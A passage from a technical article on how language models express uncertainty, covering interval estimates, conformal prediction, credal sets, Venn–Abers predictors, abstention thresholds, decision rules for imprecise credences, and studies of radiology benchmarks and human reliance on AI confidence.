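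All these figures measure ranking, so they don't show that the intervals contain the right probability. Halving the width of every interval would leave the table unchanged. The score also doesn't depend on where an interval lies, so 40% to 45% counts as more certain than 80% to 95%. A direct check would collect many answers with an interval of, say, 80% to 90% and see whether the share of correct answers falls in that range. The researchers also compared the scores with a reference distribution, based on how often questions and answers occur together in a large body of text. The interval scores did well, but that comparison also measured ranking.

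Single numbers were more useful on questions with several correct answers. The ticket prices detected such questions better than the other methods compared. When a question could be ambiguous and the model could also lack knowledge, multiplying a score based on the prices by one based on the intervals separated right answers from wrong ones better than the single-number methods did.

In another experiment on AmbigQA, Yang and colleagues compared each model's answer with the answers that various rules would pick from its stated probabilities. Picking the answer with the highest lower probability matched the model's choice most often, ahead of picking the highest upper probability, the highest single probability or the highest average over several clarified versions of the question. This fits a cautious reasoner with imprecise credences. However, a lower probability is also one number, so the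 result would also fit a model with precise credences if asking for a lower bound happened to reveal them more accurately than asking for a probability.

### Stated intervals for numerical answers

An interval for a numerical answer is easy to check because it either contains the true value or doesn't. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) introduced FermiEval, a test built from Science Olympiad questions that call for a rough estimate, such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). The models had to give a lowest and a highest power of ten, with a stated probability that the true answer lay between them.

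The models' 99% intervals contained the true answer only about 65% of the time, on average. The requested confidence level made little difference. GPT-4o mini's intervals contained the true answer 63% of the time when the researchers asked for 90% intervals and 64% when they asked for 99%. The main results come from small models by OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the best current models may do better.

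The researchers tested two remedies. The first derives the interval from token probabilities. The model answers with a single power of ten, and the engineer collects the most probable values until their probabilities add up to the target, such as 99%. The second, a form of conformal prediction, starts from the intervals the model states and uses 500 questions with known answers to measure how far each correct answer fell outside its interval. For a 99% target, the engineer takes the 496th smallest of these distances and extends every new interval by that amount at both ends.

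The table gives GPT-4o mini's results. The Winkler score is the width of an interval plus a penalty if the interval misses the answer, so lower is better. At the 99% level, missing by one power of ten adds as much to the score as widening the interval by 200 powers of ten.

| Target | Coverage, stated | Coverage, token probabilities | Score, stated | Score, token probabilities | Score, conformal |
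| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 | 20.8 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 | 42.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 | 109.0 |

GPT-4o mini's token probabilities evidently reflected much more uncertainty than the intervals it wrote. The conformal correction brought coverage close to the target for all three models and lowered their average score at the 99% level by 59%. But good coverage doesn't make an interval informative. A score of 109 is large when the unit is a power of ten, so either the corrected intervals must have been extremely wide or the few remaining misses must have been very large.

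Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model considers only a slice of its own distribution each time it answers, and so leaves out the tails. If so, coverage would stop rising once it reached the size of the slice, however high the target. They prove that, under this hypothesis, an engineer could recover the full interval by requesting it many times and combining the endpoints in a particular way.

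### Conformal prediction and sets of answers

Conformal prediction works for other kinds of answers too. Caprio (2025) explains in *Towards cardinal uncertainty quantification in AI* that the method needs past cases, an acceptable error rate and a measure of how unusual each case is compared with the others. It produces a region that contains the next outcome with a probability of at least one minus the error rate.

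The guarantee requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that the order in which they arrive carries no information. In FermiEval, the distance by which a new interval misses is then equally likely to have any rank among the 501 old and new distances. The probability that it is among the 496 smallest is 496/501, or just over 99%. This result doesn't depend on how good the model is.

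For multiple-choice questions, the region is a set of options. Suppose an engineer has 99 questions with known answers and wants 90% coverage. The engineer can measure the strangeness of each question as one minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option, then take the 90th smallest value. If that value is 0.85, the set for a new question includes every option with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives four options probabilities of 0.6, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.05, the set contains the first two.

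Such a set is a group of answer options, not an interval of probabilities. The 90% is an average over questions, so it isn't the probability that this particular set contains the right option. If history and law questions are equally common, the sets could contain the right option for every history question but for only 80% of law questions.

The size of a region is also a crude measure of uncertainty because, as Caprio points out, a region twice as large doesn't indicate twice as much uncertainty. He proves that, under certain conditions, the region is the same as one derived from a credal set based on the same data, and he proposes measuring uncertainty with that credal set, which gives a more meaningful scale.

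A set of possible outcomes gives little information about whether one answer is right. If every answer has a 70% chance of being right, the set containing only "right" has 70% coverage. To reach 90%, the system would have to report "right or wrong" in two thirds of cases, even if it knew the probability was exactly 70%. Barber (2020) therefore argues in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* that estimating the probability itself would be more useful when yes-or-no outcomes are noisy.

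### The spread among several models

One way to get a range for that probability is to train several models, or run one model several times, and take the lowest and highest probabilities. In the letter puzzle, Yang and colleagues combined GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano in this way. The width of the range was a much better indicator of which answers were correct than the average of the three probabilities.

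Researchers often treat the models' predictions, together with every weighted average of them, as a credal set. They want the true probability to lie inside this set, but the construction doesn't guarantee it. If all the models learned the same mistake from similar data, their predictions will be close together, and the range will be narrow even though the predictions are wrong.

Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025), in *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*, build credal sets from evidential networks, which estimate how many training examples of each class support a label for a new input. The networks differ only in their random starting points. If the combined uncertainty is too high, the system declines to answer and reports whether noise or missing knowledge is mainly responsible. Otherwise it returns the smallest set of labels to which every member of the credal set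 gives at least a chosen probability. For example, suppose three networks give the first three of five labels these probabilities:

| Network | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

For a 90% target, the system needs all three labels, because networks B and C give the first two only 0.80.

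A version that needs less computation uses one network and a number d chosen by the designer. Each label's probability may grow by a factor of up to 1 + d before the system rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With d = 1, a probability of 0.70 becomes a range from about 0.54 to 0.82. As with Walley's s, the designer's choice of d partly determines the width of the range.

The labels are guaranteed to include the correct one with the chosen probability if the true distribution lies in the set. The researchers tested both versions on images of digits and small photographs, and report competitive accuracy and good detection of unfamiliar images. The version with several networks always abstains when it has at least as many networks as there are possible labels, so it would not suit a question with only two possible labels, such as "is this answer right?"

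Using a credal set without checking it against data can be risky. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) tested credal sets built from ensembles, without assuming that they contained the true probabilities. Prediction sets based directly on these credal sets were the smallest but missed their coverage target in every case, so the paper used held-out labelled data to correct them.

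### Testing a credal set

Each case usually has only one outcome, so researchers can't see the true probability and check whether it lies in the set. *On the Calibration of Probabilistic Classifier Sets* (Mortier, Bengs and colleagues, 2022) uses a weaker test, which counts a set as calibrated if some weighted average of its members is calibrated. Ensembles of deep neural networks often failed this test. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues, 2025) lets the weights vary from case to case, since different models may do well on different kinds of input.

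A set that fails the newer test can't contain the true probabilities everywhere, but one that passes may still miss them. The model that answers short and long questions about history and law is an example. One of its four forecasters uses the overall success rate, another uses the subject, and a third uses the length. Each of these three is calibrated, so a credal set built from them passes the test.

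| Questions | Forecasts | Range | Actual rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short history | 0.7, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Long history | 0.7, 0.9, 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Short law | 0.7, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Long law | 0.7, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.4 |

The range misses the actual rate on half the questions.

Researchers more often test the spread indirectly, by checking whether it grows on unfamiliar data. Mortier and colleagues note that several studies doubt the value of such tests, because the training and test data come from different sources. The spread can grow on unfamiliar data and still be far too narrow on ordinary data.

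### The limit on intervals for one answer

Barber proves that the difficulty goes beyond testing. As with the X-ray scans, single outcomes can't distinguish a model that has a 70% chance of being right on every question from one that always gets the same 70% of questions right. An interval from 65% to 75% contains the true chance on every question for the first model but on none for the second, whose true chances are all either 0% or 100%.

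An interval method whose guarantee holds for any data must therefore allow for the second case, and its intervals must often reach 0 or 1. For a 90% guarantee and a true chance of success of 70% on every question, Barber's formula gives a minimum average width of 0.83, however many answers someone has marked. If the true chance is 99%, the minimum is 0.05.

The proof assumes that no question ever recurs exactly. An engineer can get narrower intervals by also assuming, for example, that similar questions have similar chances of success, but the intervals are then only as good as that assumption. If a model's answers vary, repeated attempts at the same question would help narrow the interval. Otherwise, the engineer can estimate the success rate for a class of questions instead of for a single answer, and ordinary confidence intervals for that rate narrow with more data.

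The same problem affects attempts to correct a spread. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a Beta distribution to represent the confidence that readers take from phrases such as "I believe". It adjusts the distribution's mean to match graded answers but leaves the concentration, which controls its spread, unchanged because right and wrong labels give no target for it.

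### Venn–Abers predictors

*Venn-Abers Predictors* (Vovk and Petej, 2012) offers a different guarantee, which applies to a pair of probabilities. The method needs a record of past answers, each with a confidence score and marked right or wrong. For a new answer, it adds the answer to the record marked wrong, fits isotonic regression to the scores, and reads off a probability p₀ that the answer is right. It then repeats the calculation with the answer marked right, which gives p₁.

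A version that ignores the scores shows how this works. If 17 of 20 past answers were right, then

p₀ = 17/21 ≈ 0.81 and p₁ = 18/21 ≈ 0.86.

Walley's model gives the same interval when s = 1, even though it uses a set of priors and this method uses none.

Vovk and Petej prove that one of the two probabilities is perfectly calibrated. Suppose 18 of the 21 answers, including the new one, are right. If all orders are equally likely, the new answer is right with probability 18/21. If it is right, 17 of the other 20 are right and p₁ is 18/21. If it is wrong, 18 of the other 20 are right and p₀ is 18/21. The calibrated probability is therefore p₁ when the new answer is right and p₀ when it is wrong, so nobody can tell which to use without knowing whether the answer is right.

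The overall success rate lies between the average lower number and the average upper number, but this theorem does not guarantee that the interval between p₀ and p₁ contains the true probability for each answer. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) describes the interval as having that guarantee, but calibration only concerns the average over answers that get the same number. With a long record, p₀ and p₁ are often very close together, and Barber's result rules out a general guarantee for each answer with such a narrow interval.

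Vovk and Petej explain that the gap between the two shows how much one extra result would change the estimate, which makes it a measure of resilience. *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering* (2024) applies the method to language models' yes-or-no answers and treats a large gap as a sign that the estimate is unreliable.

Users who need one number often combine the pair as p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁). In the example, this gives 18/22 ≈ 0.82, the same estimate as from a uniform prior. A defender of single credences could fairly say that this is an ordinary precise probability. Vovk and Petej use single numbers to compare methods but recommend keeping the pair, because the gap between the two probabilities is useful information.

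### Intervals for the quality of long answers

A long answer can be partly right, which makes a single confidence ambiguous. A confidence of 70% might be the probability that a summary is perfect, or an estimate that 70% of it is correct. *Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks* (Hsu, Braylan and colleagues, 2025) uses performance interval estimation, which predicts a grade between 0 and 1 for each answer, with a 95% interval around it. Someone can later observe the grade, so coverage is as easy to check as in FermiEval.

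Two approaches were tested on 11 datasets, including summaries, translations and computer code, mostly with answers from Llama 3.2 11B. One trains a small statistical model to predict an answer's grade from a confidence signal, such as the agreement among three answers to the same request. The other gives a language model up to 16 graded examples and asks it for a grade and an interval.

Most of the intervals were too narrow. Those based on the best agreement measure covered about 79% of the grades on average, instead of 95%. Intervals based on verbalised confidence covered only about 6% or 16%, depending on how the researchers asked for it. Intervals that the language model stated itself covered less than half. The researchers attribute much of the shortfall in the first approach to the type of statistical model they chose. Another type had much better coverage but did worse on other measures.

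The error of the predicted grades stopped falling after about 16 training examples. This is encouraging for anyone with few graded answers, but the conformal correction needs at least 19 to guarantee 95% coverage. With fewer, even the largest observed miss is too small to set the margin. Most of the grades also came from automatic measures or another language model, so intervals that always contained those grades could still miss the grade a human reader would give.

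### What happens when the questions change

Distribution shift removes the conformal guarantee because old and new questions are no longer exchangeable. In the example with full coverage of history questions and 80% coverage of law questions, average coverage falls from 90% to 84% if four fifths of the questions are about law. As with single probabilities, calibrating each subject separately protects only against a change in the mix of subjects. FermiEval did not test its correction under distribution shift, since its calibration and test questions came from the same collection.

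Venn–Abers predictors rely on a similar assumption, and their intervals don't show when it fails. In the version without scores, 170 right answers out of 200 give an interval from about 0.846 to 0.851. If the success rate at a new company is 70%, the interval doesn't change until someone adds marked answers from that company. The version with scores can give a wider interval where past scores are sparse, but it can't detect that answers with a familiar score have become less reliable.

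Credal and evidential networks can respond to unfamiliar inputs without new labels, because their members' predictions may differ more on those inputs. Caprio and colleagues report that their sets of labels grew when they tested on different kinds of images. The guarantee still depends on the true distribution being in the credal set, and the networks may all assign high probability to the wrong label when a new input resembles an old one.

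Intervals that a model gives on request come with no guarantee, even before the questions change. A model might widen them when it detects that a question is unusual, as GPT-5-mini did when it had seen few examples of the letter puzzle, but it is less likely to do so when it doesn't detect the change. To check whether the intervals are wide enough, an engineer would have to mark some answers to the new questions, and could also use those marks to recalibrate a single probability.

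## Deciding when to answer, abstain or hand over

A system that has a single probability of being right can decide whether to answer by comparing it with a threshold. If a right answer earns 1 point, silence earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, a system with probability p of being right expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

points from answering. This is positive exactly when p is above t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points, so answering gains 0.2 points on average at 80% confidence and loses 0.2 at 70%.

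If the system can also hand the question to a person, only the threshold for answering changes. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and using a specialist who is right 90% of the time takes off 0.3 points. Handing over is then worth an average of 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.3 points, so the system should answer only if its probability of being right is above 0.825.

### Stating the threshold in the question

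Most tests of language models in effect set t at zero, because "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer. A model then does best by guessing, however unsure it is. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) found that nine of ten influential benchmarks gave no credit for admitting ignorance. It proposes stating the threshold and the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, with penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points for thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. Ideally the penalty would match the harm of a mistake, but that harm differs between users. Stating a threshold at least puts every model under the same known rules, even if the value is somewhat arbitrary.

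Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this with four frontier models on 4,326 short factual questions. With one exception, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered.

The instructions also changed which of two older models was more accurate. Without a stated rule, o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and GPT-5-mini 16.0%, although o4-mini gave wrong answers to 76.8% and GPT-5-mini to 20.8%. With an instruction to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy without the rule came from abstaining more often rather than from being less able to answer.

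A model can pass such a test without stating a probability, by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold. An examiner can still infer a number by varying the threshold. If the model answers a question at t = 0.7 but declines it at t = 0.8, it is acting as if its credence lay between the two. The method is harder to apply in ordinary use because, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users rarely state a threshold.

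### Acting on an interval

Suppose t = 0.75 and the system has an interval of 0.60 to 0.85 for the probability that its answer is right. Answering is worth −0.6 points at the lower end and +0.4 at the upper end, so the system needs a decision rule as well as the interval to decide whether to answer.

Several economists and philosophers have proposed a cautious rule, which picks the option whose worst expected result is best. Isaac Levi's more permissive rule allows any option that is best according to at least one member of the credal set, subject to further conditions that depend on the person's values. The table leaves out those conditions and adds a third rule, which is to act on the midpoint of the interval.

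| Threshold | Best worst case | Best by some member | Midpoint (0.725) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| 0.7 | Abstain | Either | Answer |
| 0.75 | Abstain | Either | Abstain |
| 0.9 | Abstain | Abstain | Abstain |

Under the cautious rule, this system behaves at every threshold like one with a precise credence of 0.60. The permissive rule doesn't determine what the system should do at thresholds between 0.60 and 0.85, so a programmer has to decide.

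The cautious rule fits some choices that many people make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Ellsberg's urn of 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people prefer betting on red to betting on blue, but also prefer betting on "not red" to betting on "not blue". No precise credence can explain both preferences in someone who maximises expected winnings, since the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second the opposite. The cautious rule gives both preferences, because the probability of blue could be as low as 0 and that of "not blue" as low as one third. Al-Najjar and Weinstein instead explain these preferences by people's suspicion that anyone who offers them a bet has an advantage.

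### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that no decision rule for imprecise credences is acceptable, and that a perfectly rational person must therefore have precise ones. In his example, someone who cares only about money knows they will get two offers in quick succession and that their opinion about some claim H won't change in between.

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

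Taking both bets gains $5 whether or not H is true. Bet A has a positive expected value for anyone whose credence in H is below 0.6, and Bet B for anyone whose credence is above 0.4, so a person with a precise credence will always want to take at least one. But if a person's credence runs from 0.1 to 0.8, the expected value of Bet A could be as low as −$5 and that of Bet B as low as −$7.50. The permissive rule allows this person to refuse both bets, and the cautious rule requires it if applied to each bet separately. Someone who refuses both gives up a certain $5. Elga thinks it is obvious that no perfectly rational person would do this, and says he has no further argument for anyone who disagrees.

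With an interval from 0.60 to 0.85, the cautious rule does not refuse both of these bets, because Bet B is worth at least $5 at every point in the interval. However, Elga notes that for any imprecise credence, there is some pair of bets that such a rule would refuse even though together they guarantee a gain. For this system, the first bet could be the scoring rule, which wins 1 point if the answer is right and loses 3 if it is wrong. The second could lose 0.8 points if the answer is right and win 3.2 if it is wrong. Together they gain 0.2 points either way, but the cautious rule judges them separately and refuses both, because the first has a worst expected result of −0.6 and the second of −0.2.

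### Replies to Elga

Levi accepted that refusing both bets can be rational. He thought that someone with several permissible probabilities need not use the same one for both decisions. General George Marshall reportedly said that a coward is someone who will take neither side of a bet at certain odds. Teddy Seidenfeld, whose view was similar to Levi's, answered that "cowards may be rational".

Other defenders of imprecise credences want a rule that lets a person refuse either bet when it is offered alone but forbids refusing both. Elga considers several candidates. The midpoint rule forbids refusing both, but under it a person whose credence in H runs from 0.1 to 0.8 must value a $100 ticket on H at exactly $45. Someone who accepts an exact price has little reason to object to an exact credence. Another proposal says that choices narrow the interval, so refusing Bet A leaves only credences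 from 0.6 to 0.8, all of which favour Bet B. By the same logic, a person who decided to wear a rain poncho would have to become more confident of rain, even though that decision is no evidence about the weather.

A third proposal is that someone who refuses Bet A must plan to take Bet B and then keep to the plan. Elga objects with the example of Sally, who cares only about money and has just refused Bet A. She stands to win or lose the same amounts on Bet B as she would if it were the only bet she had ever been offered. He argues that if she could rationally refuse Bet B in that case, she can also rationally refuse it after refusing Bet A.

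Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that an imprecise believer can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also denies that Elga has proved his case.

The cautious rule offers a reply to the argument about Sally, provided that the person looks ahead and counts their total winnings. Once they hold Bet A, refusing Bet B leaves a worst expected result of −$5, while taking it guarantees +$5, so under the rule they should take it. Knowing this, they should take Bet A at the start, because if they refused it they would refuse Bet B too and end with nothing. They never have to keep to a plan that they would rather abandon, so the argument doesn't apply to them. The permissive rule, however, allows a person to refuse Bet A because H may be probable, and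 then to refuse Bet B because H may be improbable. Preventing this requires some kind of commitment between the two decisions.

### Ten thousand decisions

If an AI system faces the pair of bets on its answers 10,000 times and judges each offer separately by the cautious rule, it gives up a guaranteed 2,000 points. It can avoid this loss by looking ahead, but only if it can connect the two offers. Two copies of a model that each handle one offer, without seeing what the other did, can't do this unless a developer sets a policy for both in advance.

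Giving every copy the same precise credence is simpler. At 0.725, every copy handling the first bet refuses it and every copy handling the second takes it, so they never refuse both. The result still depends on that credence being roughly right. If 85% of the answers are right, the system loses 2,000 points on the second bet, whereas taking both bets would have gained 2,000.

Most systems only choose between answering and abstaining, and nobody offers them the opposite bet, so a different problem matters more. Suppose the 10,000 questions are all of one kind, the success rate is fixed somewhere between 60% and 85%, and someone marks each answer as soon as the system gives it. With t = 0.75, answering every question would gain 4,000 points on average if the rate were 85% and lose 6,000 if it were 60%.

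One sensible policy is to answer 100 questions as a trial and continue only if at least 75 answers are right. If the system is right 85% of the time, it will almost always continue and earn nearly 4,000 points. If it is right 60% of the time, it will almost always stop, having lost about 60 points. The policy does worst when the system is right slightly above 70% of the time, because it sometimes passes the trial by luck, but the average loss is still below 400 points.

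Under the cautious rule, the system rejects this trial even when it evaluates the whole policy at once, because abstaining every time guarantees a score of zero and the trial might lose points. It would therefore abstain 10,000 times and learn nothing about its success rate. A system with precise probabilities that considered success rates of 60% and 85% equally likely would also decline a question asked on its own, since its credence in success would be 0.725. But it would run the trial, because it would expect to gain nearly 2,000 points.

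The rule is at fault here, not the interval. Decision theorists also use a rule that compares policies by their largest regret, which is the most a policy can fall short of what someone who knew the success rate would have earned. Never answering can fall short by 4,000 points and answering everything by 6,000, while the trial's average shortfall never exceeds about 400. A system with an interval can follow this rule and run the trial without deciding how probable each success rate is.

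### When a further check is worth its price

The same issue arises for a single question if the system can get more information before deciding. Two systems might each be 72.5% confident of an answer, again with t = 0.75. The first has thousands of marked answers to similar questions, and 72.5% of them were right. The second assigns equal probability to the question being of a kind it gets right 60% of the time and a kind it gets right 85% of the time. Without more information, both should abstain.

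If a quick check can reveal the kind of question, the second system will answer half the time, with an expected gain of 0.4 points per answer, and abstain otherwise. The check is therefore worth up to 0.2 points to the second system. It is worth nothing to the first system, whose estimate would stay at 72.5%. The two estimates are equal but differ in resilience, so the systems should act differently.

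A check that reveals whether the answer is right is worth the same to both. They would give the answer if it passed and abstain if it failed, which is worth 0.725 points on average. So the firmness of an estimate affects the value of partial information, such as the type of question or a second opinion, but not the value of knowing for certain whether the answer is right.

Reporting a range of 0.60 to 0.85 instead of 72.5% helps only if the system has a suitable rule for acting on the range. The cautious rule would trade up to 0.60 points for the answer key but none to learn the kind of question, since in the worst case the question is of the harder kind and the check uses up points without any benefit. A second-order distribution gives the check a definite value, but that value depends on the weights it gives the two kinds of question. If the easier kind had a probability of 10% instead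 of 50%, the check would be worth 0.04 points.

### Radiologists and models on the same cases

In July 2026, the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India released RadLE 2.0, a radiology test that lets AI models abstain. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, the lab gave 200 cases to 16 models and a panel of radiologists. For each case, a model had to give a diagnosis with a confidence from 0 to 4 or say that it didn't know. A right diagnosis at high confidence earned full points, a wrong one lost as many, and "I don't know" scored zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

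Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy of the models, close to that of the radiologists, but it scored lower than Claude Fable 5. A year earlier, the main gap was in accuracy. In the first version of the test, radiologists diagnosed 83% of cases correctly and the best model about 30%. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) then reported 51% for Gemini 3.0 Pro and 45% for trainees. On the new test, the most accurate model differs from the radiologists mainly in how it uses its confidence and when it abstains.

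The lab found that several models would have scored much better if they had abstained more often. Open-weight models and models built for medicine attempted nearly every case and were often wrong at medium or high confidence. Yet another model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, led a separate index of readiness to hand cases over to a specialist.

The scoring rule has a weakness as a test of calibration. When a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. If lower confidence levels shrink both amounts equally, a model with a 55% chance of being right gets its best expected score by claiming full confidence. The score therefore rewards models for abstaining below 50%, but not for distinguishing 60% from 95%. A hospital would probably want a model to hand over cases even when its confidence was well above 50%.

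### What people do with a stated accuracy

When a person makes the final decision, the form of the self-estimate matters too. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 online participants to predict whether people in census data earned more than $80,000 a year. After 10 practice cases, each participant judged 40 more for a bonus. Most saw suggestions from an AI system that was right 80% of the time, and the researchers varied what other information came with the suggestions.

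| Information | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| No AI | 78.0% |
| Suggestion only | 79.0% |
| Suggestion and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% |
| Suggestion and confidence in it | 82.5% |
| Suggestion and accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than the group without AI. The overall accuracy was the same for every suggestion, but the confidence and the accuracy on similar people varied from case to case. To calculate the accuracy on similar people, the researchers trained a second model on the first model's mistakes and used it to sort people into groups, which in effect chose a reference class for each suggestion.

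The researchers had also arranged for the extra information to be misleading in half of the cases where the AI was wrong. The odds that participants would follow a wrong suggestion, compared with those who saw only the suggestion, changed as follows:

| When the AI was wrong and the extra information was | Confidence | Accuracy on similar people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suitably low | 39% lower | 45% lower |
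| Misleadingly high | 179% higher | 88% higher |

Both kinds of information helped when accurate and did harm when inaccurate. Information about accuracy on similar people looks slightly safer, but the differences between the two groups were not statistically significant.

*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026) uses these results to recommend that medical AI systems tell physicians how well they did on similar past cases. Its abstract calls this information especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results don't support so strong a claim, because misleadingly high figures of this kind made people more likely to accept a wrong suggestion. Showing plain confidence raised scores at least as much, and the participants were members of the public guessing incomes, not physicians. No group saw an interval, so the experiment did not test whether people would decide better with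 "between 60% and 85%" than with a single number.
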